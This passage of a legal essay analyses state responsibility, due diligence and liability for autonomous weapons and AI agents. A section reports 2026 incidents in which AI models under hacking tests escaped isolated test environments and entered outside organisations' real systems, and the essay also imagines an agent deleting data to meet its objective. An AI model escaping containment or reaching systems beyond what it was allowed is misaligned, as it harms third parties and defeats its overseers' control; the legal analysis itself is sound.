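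When someone hijacks an agent, its owner is no longer the one using it. Suppose a state's intelligence service runs an agent to monitor its own networks, and criminals take it over and use it to break into a foreign bank. The intrusion is not the state's act, because the criminals are not its organs and it did not instruct them. If the hijackers work for another government's army or intelligence service, the intrusion is that government's act. Article 6, which covers organs that one state places at another's disposal, does not apply, because the first state did not lend the agent.

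A state that loses control of an agent is still responsible for what its own staff did, such as leaving the agent unprotected. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual's warning that tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. The warning protects states from false accusations, but it also makes "we were hacked" a convenient excuse, especially since the accused state usually holds the logs that could show whether it is true.

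### When nobody intended the harm

Once conduct is attributed to a state, the claimant must show that the conduct broke a rule. A machine's error can be a breach under some rules, because the 2001 articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement that the state be at fault.

The IHL rules on attack mostly allow for honest mistakes. A crew that sent a drone after tanks did not make civilians the object of an attack, even if the drone hit a bus. If the crew had checked the road and the drone hit the bus because of a fault nobody could have found, they probably did not break the rule on precautions either. They probably broke it if they knew about the fault and launched anyway.

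*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines a different rule, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans states from using force against each other. That rule would matter if the drone drifted across a border and hit a village in a country that was not at war.

Most writers hold that a state breaks the prohibition on the use of force only if it intends to use force, but they disagree about what it must intend. The strictest version requires the state to hit its intended target. The version that Buchan, a law professor at Reading, finds most common requires an intention to use force against that particular state, so a stray strike on a village in a state that was not the target would not count. The loosest version requires only an intention to use force somewhere, which would cover the strike on the village but not a missile launched by a technical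 fault. Buchan rejects all three and argues that intention and negligence are both irrelevant to whether a state has broken the rule.

Both sides of the debate over whether a mistaken attack breaches the ban on force cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The pilots had an outdated map and thought they were attacking a Yugoslav target. China did not explicitly accuse the United States of breaching the ban, and other writers take this as a sign that the ban does not cover mistakes. Buchan replies that China said its embassy had been "attacked" and called the incident a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter.

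Buchan also draws on governments' published statements about cyber operations. None makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach, and Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A government that leaves intent out of a statement has not necessarily rejected its relevance, and in 2012 the United States listed intent among the factors it would consider. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent, which suggests that it thought fault mattered.

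Buchan's practical argument is stronger. If intention were necessary, a state would not break the ban when its air defences shot down another country's aircraft by mistake, or when software meant only to guard its own networks malfunctioned and attacked someone else's. It is also very hard to prove what a state intended.

### What a state should have expected

Buchan uses causation so that states don't have to answer for everything their machines do. The harm must be something that would not have happened without the state's conduct, which is nearly always true once the state has launched the machine. It must also be something that a reasonable state in the same position would have expected. Buchan prefers this to a requirement that the harm be "direct", which would leave out damage that spreads from one computer network to another, and to the American wording "proximately result in", which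 is vague.

If a state's surveillance drone crashes into a neighbour's town in a storm that was forecast, the state is responsible. It would not be responsible if it had launched the drone in good weather and an exceptionally severe storm had then struck. The same reasoning applies to jamming. If a similar drone had already crashed after jamming, the state should have expected it to happen again, whereas an unprecedented and very sophisticated attack breaks the chain of causation. Marques reaches much the same conclusion and would require states to anticipate known techniques for tricking AI systems, such as feeding them corrupted training data.

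The test differs from negligence in some cases and comes close to it in others. Buchan imagines a state that plants an AI program in a foreign nuclear plant's isolated network. A technician accidentally lets it out, and it damages computers in other countries. Buchan would hold the state responsible even if it had taken reasonable steps to contain the program, because it could have foreseen that such a program might escape. But Buchan would excuse a state whose system was tricked into attacking the wrong object if the state had tested the system to industry standards and the system had resisted such tricks before. Those conditions are largely about how careful the state was, as in negligence.

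Good testing also creates a problem, because the army then knows how often to expect errors. Suppose a drone picks the wrong object once in 200 flights. An error is unlikely on any one flight, but over 1,000 flights the army should expect about five. Buchan does not settle whether those five strikes were reasonably expected. They probably should count as expected, because the army decided to fly the missions knowing roughly how many there would be. Otherwise, a state that had measured its error rate precisely could avoid responsibility for every error by arguing that an error was unlikely on that particular flight.

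The same reasoning applies to AI agents that states use. Buchan considers a program that an intelligence service sends to copy files from another country, and that deletes data or shuts down networks to meet its objective. Buchan did not think the technology had reached this point, but agents have since left companies' test environments. Buchan accepts, as more and more governments do, that deleting data can count as force if the damage is serious enough. On Buchan's view, a state that launches such a program without being reasonably confident about what it will do should answer for the force that results. If the damage is too slight to count as force, other rules may still apply, such as the rule on sovereignty.

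### A malfunction as an excuse

A state that has broken a rule may still have a defence, and the most promising one for a malfunction is force majeure, under Article 23. It excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to comply with the obligation. The classic example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into another country's airspace.

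A software fault in the stray drone may well have been unforeseen. It is harder to argue that the fault was beyond the state's control, since the state chose, tested and launched the drone, and harder still to argue that the state could not comply, since it could have kept the drone on the ground. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration of 1990, France claimed force majeure to excuse its failure to return two agents to the Pacific island where it had promised New Zealand to keep them. The tribunal rejected the claim because force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, not just difficulty. The commission's commentary also rules out the defence if the state's own neglect caused the situation, even if the injury was accidental.

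The defence of force majeure in Article 23 has two exceptions. A state cannot use it if the situation was due to the state's own conduct, alone or combined with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk of that situation. Under the commentary, a state assumes the risk only if it accepts it unequivocally, and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. A government does not do this merely by launching a machine it cannot fully predict, so the exception for the state's own conduct would usually be more useful to a victim. A treaty could change this with one sentence, in which each party accepts towards the others the risk that its autonomous systems will malfunction.

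Force majeure is most plausible as a defence when a very skilled attacker takes over a well-protected system. The state would often not need it, because on Buchan's test the attack was unforeseeable and the state did not break the ban on force. The two arguments differ in the burden of proof, because the claimant has to prove the breach, including causation, while the state has to prove its defence. Article 26 also removes such defences for peremptory norms, the rules from which no state may depart. The commission's 2022 list of these norms includes the basic rules of IHL, so force majeure would be a weak answer to a serious violation in war.

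### Clauses on offer

The most modest proposal is already in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft. Under that draft, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, since responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The group adopted a similar principle in 2019. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the sentence in March, but told the group that accountability can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control of the weapons. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomes the fact that the revised text still covers human responsibility and accountability.

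The sentence rules out blaming the machine, but it does not help decide which state is responsible for a weapon that one state built, another supplied and a militia launched. The words "for their decisions" are also a poor choice, because a government could accept responsibility for deciding to launch the drone and deny that it decided to hit the bus. "For their use" would be safer, because a state that launches a weapon is using it whatever target the weapon then selects.

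A **presumption against the deploying state** would go further by making the state prove that it was not responsible. The model clause by Nayak and colleagues does roughly this for cyber weapons, with an exception for well-controlled systems. They score a state on how well it can understand, predict and override the system, intervene in time, and audit the system afterwards. By their scoring, the exception would seldom help a state after an attack on a purely civilian target such as a hospital, because the pass mark is 0.98 out of 1 and their hypothetical well-run system scores 0.91. But the weights are illustrative, and negotiators could set the pass mark lower.

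A bigger problem is that the clause's main sentence covers only harm from a system's action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The clause therefore does not apply when an army's agent does something nobody authorised, which is when a victim would need it most.

A presumption would be more useful in the proxy and hijacking cases, where existing law helps victims less. A treaty could presume that a state controlled an operation if the state supplied the autonomous weapon and kept technical control over its targets, area or updates. It could also presume that an agent running on a government's accounts was working for that government. The state could rebut either presumption with its own records. Governments would object that a rival might hijack a weapon to frame them. This objection is serious, so credible evidence of a hijacking should be enough to rebut the presumption.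 Governments would also object that their records are secret, but this objection is weaker because it would leave the victim to prove its case from records that only the state can see.

### The model law on automated contracting

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) already contains a rule for attributing a machine's act to a person. The UN's commission on international trade law published the model law, with an official guide, as a template for national legislation, and the General Assembly recommended it to states in December 2024. It covers only contracts.

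Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 pumps instead of 10. If the buyer and the seller have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an order is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, under Article 7 of the model law, the order is attributed to the person who used the system to place orders, and the buyer cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. Once the order is attributed to the buyer, Article 8 offers some protection against the mistake. The seller cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

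The model law defines an automated system as one that can act without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The guide explains that, because of the word "necessary", a system still counts as automated even if somebody happens to be watching it. The drafters avoided "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known about each step.

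The model law fills a small gap in the 2001 articles, which connect persons to states but do not connect machines to persons. A lawyer could use the model law to attribute a machine's act to a person, then use the articles to decide whether that person's act is a state's. The wiping of the hospital's database belongs to the company, because the company used the agent, and the articles do not attribute the company's act to a state. In the hijacking case, the words "for that purpose" point to the criminals, since the intelligence service was not using its agent to enter a bank. The proxy case fits less well, because the model law attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, whereas a militia and its supplier may both deserve to be held responsible for a strike.

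The guide also stresses that attribution under this rule does not decide liability. A treaty that borrowed the rule would need the same reservation, or a company might owe compensation for every unexpected act of its agent before anyone had discussed whether it should.

### Whether a new clause would add anything

There is a strong case against a new clause for weapons that a state's own forces use. Article 4 of the 2001 articles already covers them, and a new clause could do harm. Lawyers tend to assume that every clause in a treaty changes something, so a rule that states are responsible for autonomous weapons might suggest that they are not responsible for systems just outside the definition. Article 55 also allows a special rule in a treaty to displace the general one, so a badly drafted clause, such as one that excuses unauthorised acts, would replace a good rule with a worse one.

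The general rule clearly covers soldiers, but it is unclear whether a state that configures a militia's weapons controls the militia's operations, or whether a broad instruction to an agent covers everything the agent does to carry it out. States could wait for the ICJ to decide, but that might take decades, and the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A useful clause would leave Articles 4 and 7 as they are and state that setting a system's targets, area or permissions for a particular operation counts as controlling that operation. Together with the sentence on assumed risk, this would address the two points on which a state has the most room to argue.

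The treaty would not treat the acts of a company's agent as acts of the state. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for going that far, since it makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and supervise those companies. States can accept this for rockets because launches are few and a government can license each one. Companies and private individuals run millions of agents, and no government could approve every task. A duty to take reasonable steps against the harm that agents do abroad is much easier to accept, and most states already recognise such a duty in some form.

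## Due diligence: the duty to prevent harm by others

The company's home state may have broken its duty of due diligence if it ignored a danger that it knew about or should have noticed, even though it did not wipe the foreign hospital's database itself. The duty requires reasonable effort, not a particular result, so a state that supervised the company sensibly has complied even if the hospital lost its records.

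### The cases behind the duty

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about them and gave the ships no warning. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

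The judges refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But Britain could not investigate in Albania, so they let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, provided that the inferences left no reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised companies to build mills on the river between the two countries. The ICJ held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise private operators. Before authorising a project that risks significant harm across a border, it must assess the likely impact, and it must keep monitoring once the project is running. The court found that Uruguay had not properly informed Argentina before authorising the mills, but that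 Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

Companies need a state sponsor to mine the deep seabed. In 2011, after the Pacific island state of Nauru sought to clarify sponsors' duties, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued an advisory opinion. It said that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company follow the rules, including by passing and enforcing laws, but does not guarantee that the company will comply. Riskier activities require more care, and adequate measures may become inadequate as knowledge improves. The chamber held that developing states generally have the same responsibilities as rich ones, because companies would otherwise set up in the states with the weakest requirements. AI developers could likewise choose a lenient state, and more cheaply, because they do not need a mine or a port.

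The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change described the required diligence as stringent. It held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though those emissions are not the state's own acts. What a state must do depends partly on its capabilities. The court also accepted that non-binding standards can help show what diligence requires, which could give the 2026 elements some indirect legal effect. If a state's army skipped the testing described in the elements, a claimant could cite the elements as evidence of what careful states do.

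None of these cases involved software, and the courts relied in part on specific treaties about a river, the sea and the climate. In 2025 the International Law Commission added the general topic of due diligence to its active programme and appointed its member Penelope Ridings of New Zealand to prepare reports on it. Such projects usually take years, and governments can disregard the outcome unless it reflects customary law or becomes a treaty.

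### A test with four inputs

Together, the cases suggest four questions for the hospital's government to ask about the state where the company is based:

- **Knowledge.** Did the state know of the danger, or should it have known? A complaint from the hospital's government would settle this. A published report that similar agents had broken into other companies would go some way.
- **Control.** What could the state have done? It could probably order a company on its territory to shut down the agent. It could do much less about a company that merely rented a server there.
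- **Gravity.** How likely was the harm, and how bad? A government must do more about an agent that can reach hospital servers than about one that books meeting rooms.
- **Measures.** What did the state do, and would a reasonable state with the same knowledge and means have done more?

The first three answers determine how much the fourth requires. Suppose the hospital's government reports on Monday that the agent is still deleting files, and the other state's cybersecurity agency can reach the company by telephone. If nobody has called the company by Friday, that state has almost certainly failed the test. But if the agent wiped the database in four minutes and nobody had warned the state, the claimant has to show that the state should have regulated such agents earlier. That is much harder to show, because governments disagree about how to regulate agents sensibly.

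Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government could therefore ignore every warning for years without breaching the duty, as long as the event did not happen. But as the Pulp Mills case against Uruguay showed, a state that must notify its neighbour breaches that procedural duty as soon as it fails to do so, whether or not anyone is harmed.

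### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN expert group on cybersecurity agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers. This norm is close in substance to the Corfu Channel rule, which is binding.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia, Finland, Norway, Italy and Japan have published positions that treat due diligence as a binding duty online. Britain, Israel and New Zealand do not accept this. In 2021 Britain argued that states had referred to due diligence as a non-binding norm, so there was not enough practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Israel likewise regards the existing cooperation between national cybersecurity teams as voluntary. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a duty specific to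 cyberspace had emerged.

Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that most countries have recognised the due diligence principle in cyberspace, but that states agree they need to do more work on how it applies. They will continue that work in a permanent UN forum that began meeting in 2026 and has thematic meetings scheduled for 7 to 11 December.

The binding view has the better legal argument. The ICJ stated the Corfu Channel rule in general terms, and a general rule, like IHL, does not need new state practice for each new technology. The objection is that governments deliberately chose "should" in 2015, but they may have had practical reasons. Malicious traffic crosses many countries' networks, and a strict duty might oblige all of them to monitor everything their citizens send. Supporters of the binding view do not generally claim that the duty goes that far. On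 the usual reading, a state has to act, within its means, on harm it knows about, but does not have to search for it.

So the dispute matters most after a warning. If the company's government ignores the call about the hospital, Germany would hold that it has broken the law and owes reparation. Britain would hold that it has disregarded a voluntary norm and that the hospital's government can only complain.

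### Reviews, exports and incidents involving weapons

An army's use of a weapon is the state's act, so due diligence matters more before launch and for weapons held by others. The oldest specific rule for the period before launch is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

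Reviewers of the circling drone would first ask whether it is unlawful everywhere, for example because it cannot tell tanks from tractors. They would then ask where it is lawful. If it works well on open roads but badly in towns, the review should result in a restriction that the army writes into its instructions. Article 36 does not set a procedure for reviews or require states to publish them. About 175 states are parties to the protocol, but researchers have found formal review procedures in only a small minority of them.

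Article 36 does not bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. Several of them are major producers or users of military drones. The Pentagon has required its own weapons reviews since 1974 as a matter of American policy.

The expert group's texts on reviews reflect this division. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft listed them among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked delegates in March to delete those words because reviews are already a legal obligation for parties to the protocol. By September the paragraph on reviews used "must", but the chair had also reworded it to address concerns about states' varying obligations, as In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting on 3 September. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record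 the next day that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. On that basis, a state outside the protocol that does not recognise a customary duty to conduct reviews would have almost no obligation to do so.

Software also makes a single review less reliable, because an update can change what the weapon attacks. The GGE on LAWS draft therefore called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its likely effects. The ICRC urged states to keep the July 2026 draft's requirement to test the weapons in realistic and variable operational environments. A drone trained to recognise tanks in summer might fail in snow, and tests on a dry range would not reveal this. An army can also require such tests in its contracts. A SIPRI event listed on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,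 described procurement as the stage at which many of the conditions for lawful use take practical form.

Other governments will seldom see the results. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the elements should require states to share source code or training data.

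Exports fall under a different duty. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions, which practically every state has joined, obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions in all circumstances. Everyone agrees that this covers a state's own forces and population. The ICRC and many lawyers think it also obliges states to use their influence over foreign forces, for example by training them or cutting off their arms supplies. The United States rejects this wider reading.

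Under the wider reading of due diligence, an exporter's unused ability to remotely disable loitering munitions it supplied to a militia counts heavily against it, because it could have stopped the attacks with one command. That unused ability may do little to make a raid attributable to the exporter. A government that sold rifles has no comparable option. Armenia's delegate regretted that the September text did not address transfers or the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer.

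The December draft required states to "take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress" violations of international law by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. This due diligence standard closely follows a clause in the CCW's protocol on mines, but the mines clause also mentions legislation and covers territory under a state's control. The mines clause is the safer model because an army that occupies a neighbouring region controls it. The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Because these mechanisms are internal, the crew's report on the bus goes up the chain of command, and the government of the dead passengers has no right to read it.

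Both paragraphs became weaker in the final days. In den Bosch said the revised accountability provisions better reflected states' varying obligations under IHL and that one of them now contained only the essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

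### Whether states must already regulate AI

Some lawyers argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI, even without a new treaty. An article by policy specialists in Just Security argues more modestly that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to foreign governments. The article acknowledges that responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

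That weakness is less serious than it looks, because a government only has to be able to expect that agents of a certain kind will sometimes enter other people's servers. It doesn't have to predict which servers, just as a state that licenses a chemical plant doesn't have to foresee which valve will fail.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the far more ambitious argument that international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, which it considers experts unable to put at zero. The paper relies first on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible harm does not justify delay. It contends that this is a general principle of international law and therefore binds every state. It also relies on human rights law, which obliges states to protect people's lives against private actors.

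Each step of their argument is open to challenge. They acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle remains in dispute. The 2011 seabed opinion made precaution part of a sponsoring state's due diligence but described only a trend towards making it customary law. Human rights duties protect mainly people within a state's jurisdiction, so it is doubtful whether the United States owes one to a person in Kenya endangered by a Californian model. The evidence of risk is also weak. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, but a person can call something plausible while thinking it very unlikely.

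Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to regulate does not specify whether a state must license models, cap computing power or only inspect laboratories, so a government could claim that almost any law complies. Druzin and colleagues also have to rely on precaution because the danger they discuss has never happened. A duty to prevent lesser dangers no longer has to rest on precaution. Since the summer of 2026, governments have had documented cases of agents breaking into outside organisations' systems, and ordinary due diligence is enough for known risks.

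### The agents that left their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of another company and an account on a third service.

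Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic acknowledged unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations and encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

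The duty of due diligence falls on states, in this case the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It protects other states, so a claim needs a foreign victim. Hugging Face has French founders, but it is an American company. To test the duty, suppose that one of the three organisations Anthropic's models entered was a clinic in Germany.

**Knowledge** is the most contested input. Axios reports that an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But a company's knowledge does not count as its government's, so Germany would have to argue that American officials should have foreseen such an escape, given what they knew about models that are good at finding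 security holes. This argument is reasonable for events in July and much stronger for anything later, because the disclosures were public.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but at that rate a laboratory that carries out a million runs should expect about 21 incidents. A government that knows how much testing goes on therefore cannot treat each escape as a freak event.

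**Control** is easy to establish, since both companies, their staff and much of their equipment are within reach of American law. **Gravity** is harder to establish because the disclosures concern data and access. Intruders with this much access could do great damage, but a court might doubt that the harm was significant enough. It would not doubt this if the clinic had lost patients' records.

As for **measures**, the United States could cite California's SB 53, which had been in force since January 2026, because a federal state can rely on its constituent states' laws. After the disclosures, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A German claim over the July incidents would probably fail, because no country had clearly better rules in force at the time. The United States would find it much harder to answer a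 claim over a similar incident in 2027 if it had changed nothing by then.

Due diligence applies differently when a government does the testing itself. A British government institute ran a fictional hacking exercise 122 times with agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and the agents directed some of their activity at real people and organisations. The institute is part of the British state, so running the tests was Britain's own conduct, and a foreign victim could rely on the rules of attribution.

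The European Commission responded to the American disclosures as a regulator of its own market. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect. The Commission's AI Office was to get 38 more staff, according to Fortune (2026), and a tool for employees to report illegal conduct confidentially. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the AI Act.

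In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information, and it has not fined anyone.

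Any proceedings will have to deal with a gap in the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating for this reason. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and nobody planned these incidents. The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from their development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest for models already on sale and weakest for the unreleased research model that, according to OpenAI, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

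### From a standard to a list

A treaty could keep the general duty of due diligence and add specific measures that every party must take, such as setting a deadline for reporting incidents. Outsiders can check whether a state has set a deadline far more easily than whether it acted reasonably, and a state that fails to set one breaches the treaty even if no one has been harmed. Existing laws already contain most of these measures.

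| Measure | Closest existing model | What a treaty would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | New York's RAISE Act makes large developers register, and the EU AI Act makes them notify the Commission of their most powerful models | Require approval before tests in which an agent could reach outside systems |
| Testing | The EU AI Act requires providers of those models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks | Cover tests of unreleased models |
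| Incident reports | RAISE: 72 hours. California's SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Include near misses, and make governments warn each other |
| Audits | Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Give the other parties at least a summary of the findings |

RAISE and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so only the European and Californian rules have had any time to work. None of the four laws requires a licence to train or test a model. Licensing every agent would be unworkable, but the tests that went wrong in 2026 belong to a small and unusually dangerous category. They measure how well the strongest models can hack, and only a few companies and government bodies run them. A regulator could approve the containment for such tests in advance, as nuclear regulators approve a reactor before it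 starts operating.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of hours allowed for reporting it. SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside that definition, unless the models deceived their developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Wiping the hospital's database would also fall outside it if no patient was harmed. A treaty should instead require a report of any unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage.

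Drafters also have to choose when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company concludes that an incident has happened, a company that is slow to recognise the incident gets a later deadline. OpenAI's staff did not think the alert of 27 June serious enough to stop the test, so under that rule no report was due. If the period starts when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent has left its permitted environment, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, three weeks before the public disclosure. Companies would send in more false alarms under this rule, and regulators would need enough staff to read them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers a compromise, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm.

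All these reports go from a company to its own regulator. In Corfu Channel, the court faulted Albania for failing to warn the ships. A treaty needs to require a similar warning, from the regulator to the government of the country where the affected system is. Otherwise, the hospital's government might learn of the intrusion only from news reports.

Governments and companies may treat a fixed list as all that the law requires. Under the seabed opinion, measures that are adequate now can become inadequate as knowledge changes, and a list written in 2025 would probably not have included rules for agents that escape from test environments. The treaty should therefore describe the listed measures as a minimum, keep the general duty to prevent harm in addition to them, and let the parties update the list without renegotiating the whole text.

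Revenue thresholds create a further problem. RAISE applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which suits a state that hosts the largest companies. But a small laboratory can run a dangerous test on a powerful model it downloaded for free, and a country with no large developers could adopt the entire list and have no one to supervise. Reporting duties should depend on what an agent can reach and do, even if audits remain limited to companies that can afford them.

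A state that takes and enforces every listed measure has met its duty, even if an agent escapes and wipes the hospital's records. The hospital would then have no due diligence claim against that state and would have to pay to restore its files.

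## Liability: who compensates victims and who can be punished

If a hospital has no due diligence claim, it can recover its costs only under a rule that makes someone pay without proof of a breach. Such rules are exceptions, because a state normally owes compensation only for a wrongful act.

### Reparation between states

Article 31 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a state to make full reparation for the damage its wrongful act causes, "whether material or moral". Moral damage includes grief and suffering. Under Article 34, reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction, and a state may have to combine them. If the drone strike on the bus was unlawful, the responsible state could not make restitution for the deaths, but compensation would cover medical treatment, the families'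 lost income and the bus. Satisfaction could be a formal apology.

If a foreign intelligence service had wiped the hospital's database, restitution would come first, because the service might have a copy of the records to return. Compensation would cover the cancelled operations and the cost of rebuilding the remaining records. But Article 39 reduces the payment if the victim's negligence contributed to the injury, which could apply here because the hospital had left a connection open.

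States pay compensation to other states. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the war there from 1998 to 2003. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The court awarded lump sums for deaths and injuries, property and natural resources because Congo could document few of the individual losses. Congolese families receive money only if their government passes it on.

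States also compensate victims voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. Such payments reach victims faster than a judgment would, but they depend on the goodwill of the state that caused the harm and on how much it wants to repair relations.

### Absolute liability for falling satellites

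Article II of the 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to show only that the object came from that state and caused the damage. For damage in orbit, the convention requires fault, because satellite operators have chosen a risky activity, unlike a farmer hit by a falling rocket.

The convention also defines "launching state" broadly, as any state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility the launch uses. If several states qualify, each is liable for the full compensation. A similar clause for weapons would avoid much of the argument about proxy forces. A government that supplied loitering munitions to a militia would owe compensation because it supplied them, even without proof that it controlled the raid.

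According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*, states have formally invoked the treaty once. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet military satellite, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed about C$6 million, leaving out costs it would have paid anyway, such as regular salaries. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in a settlement that included no admission of liability.

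The claim had a weak point because the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and the debris had injured nobody and broken nothing. Canada argued that radioactive contamination had damaged property by making land unfit for use. The settlement did not resolve this argument. The hospital would have the same problem with deleted files, so a treaty on agents should state that the cost of restoring data and cleaning up systems counts as damage.

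Still, the Soviet Union paid Canada for an accident with a military satellite within about three years, and Canada never had to prove what had gone wrong inside it. This is the best precedent for making states pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons. But the accident happened in peacetime, and neither government doubted whose satellite it was.

### One operator, with insurance and a cap

Nuclear power has a different system. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault. They put all the liability on the operator, so victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor. The operator must carry insurance, and the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear every claim. In exchange, national law may cap what the operator pays. The Vienna Convention originally allowed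 a cap as low as $5 million per accident. Since 2022 the Paris Convention has set the minimum at €700 million.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability made the risk insurable when governments wanted a nuclear industry. Any damage above the cap falls on public funds or on the victims. The treaties also bind only their members. The Soviet Union had joined neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation abroad. Farmers in western Europe who had to destroy contaminated produce depended mainly on their own governments for compensation.

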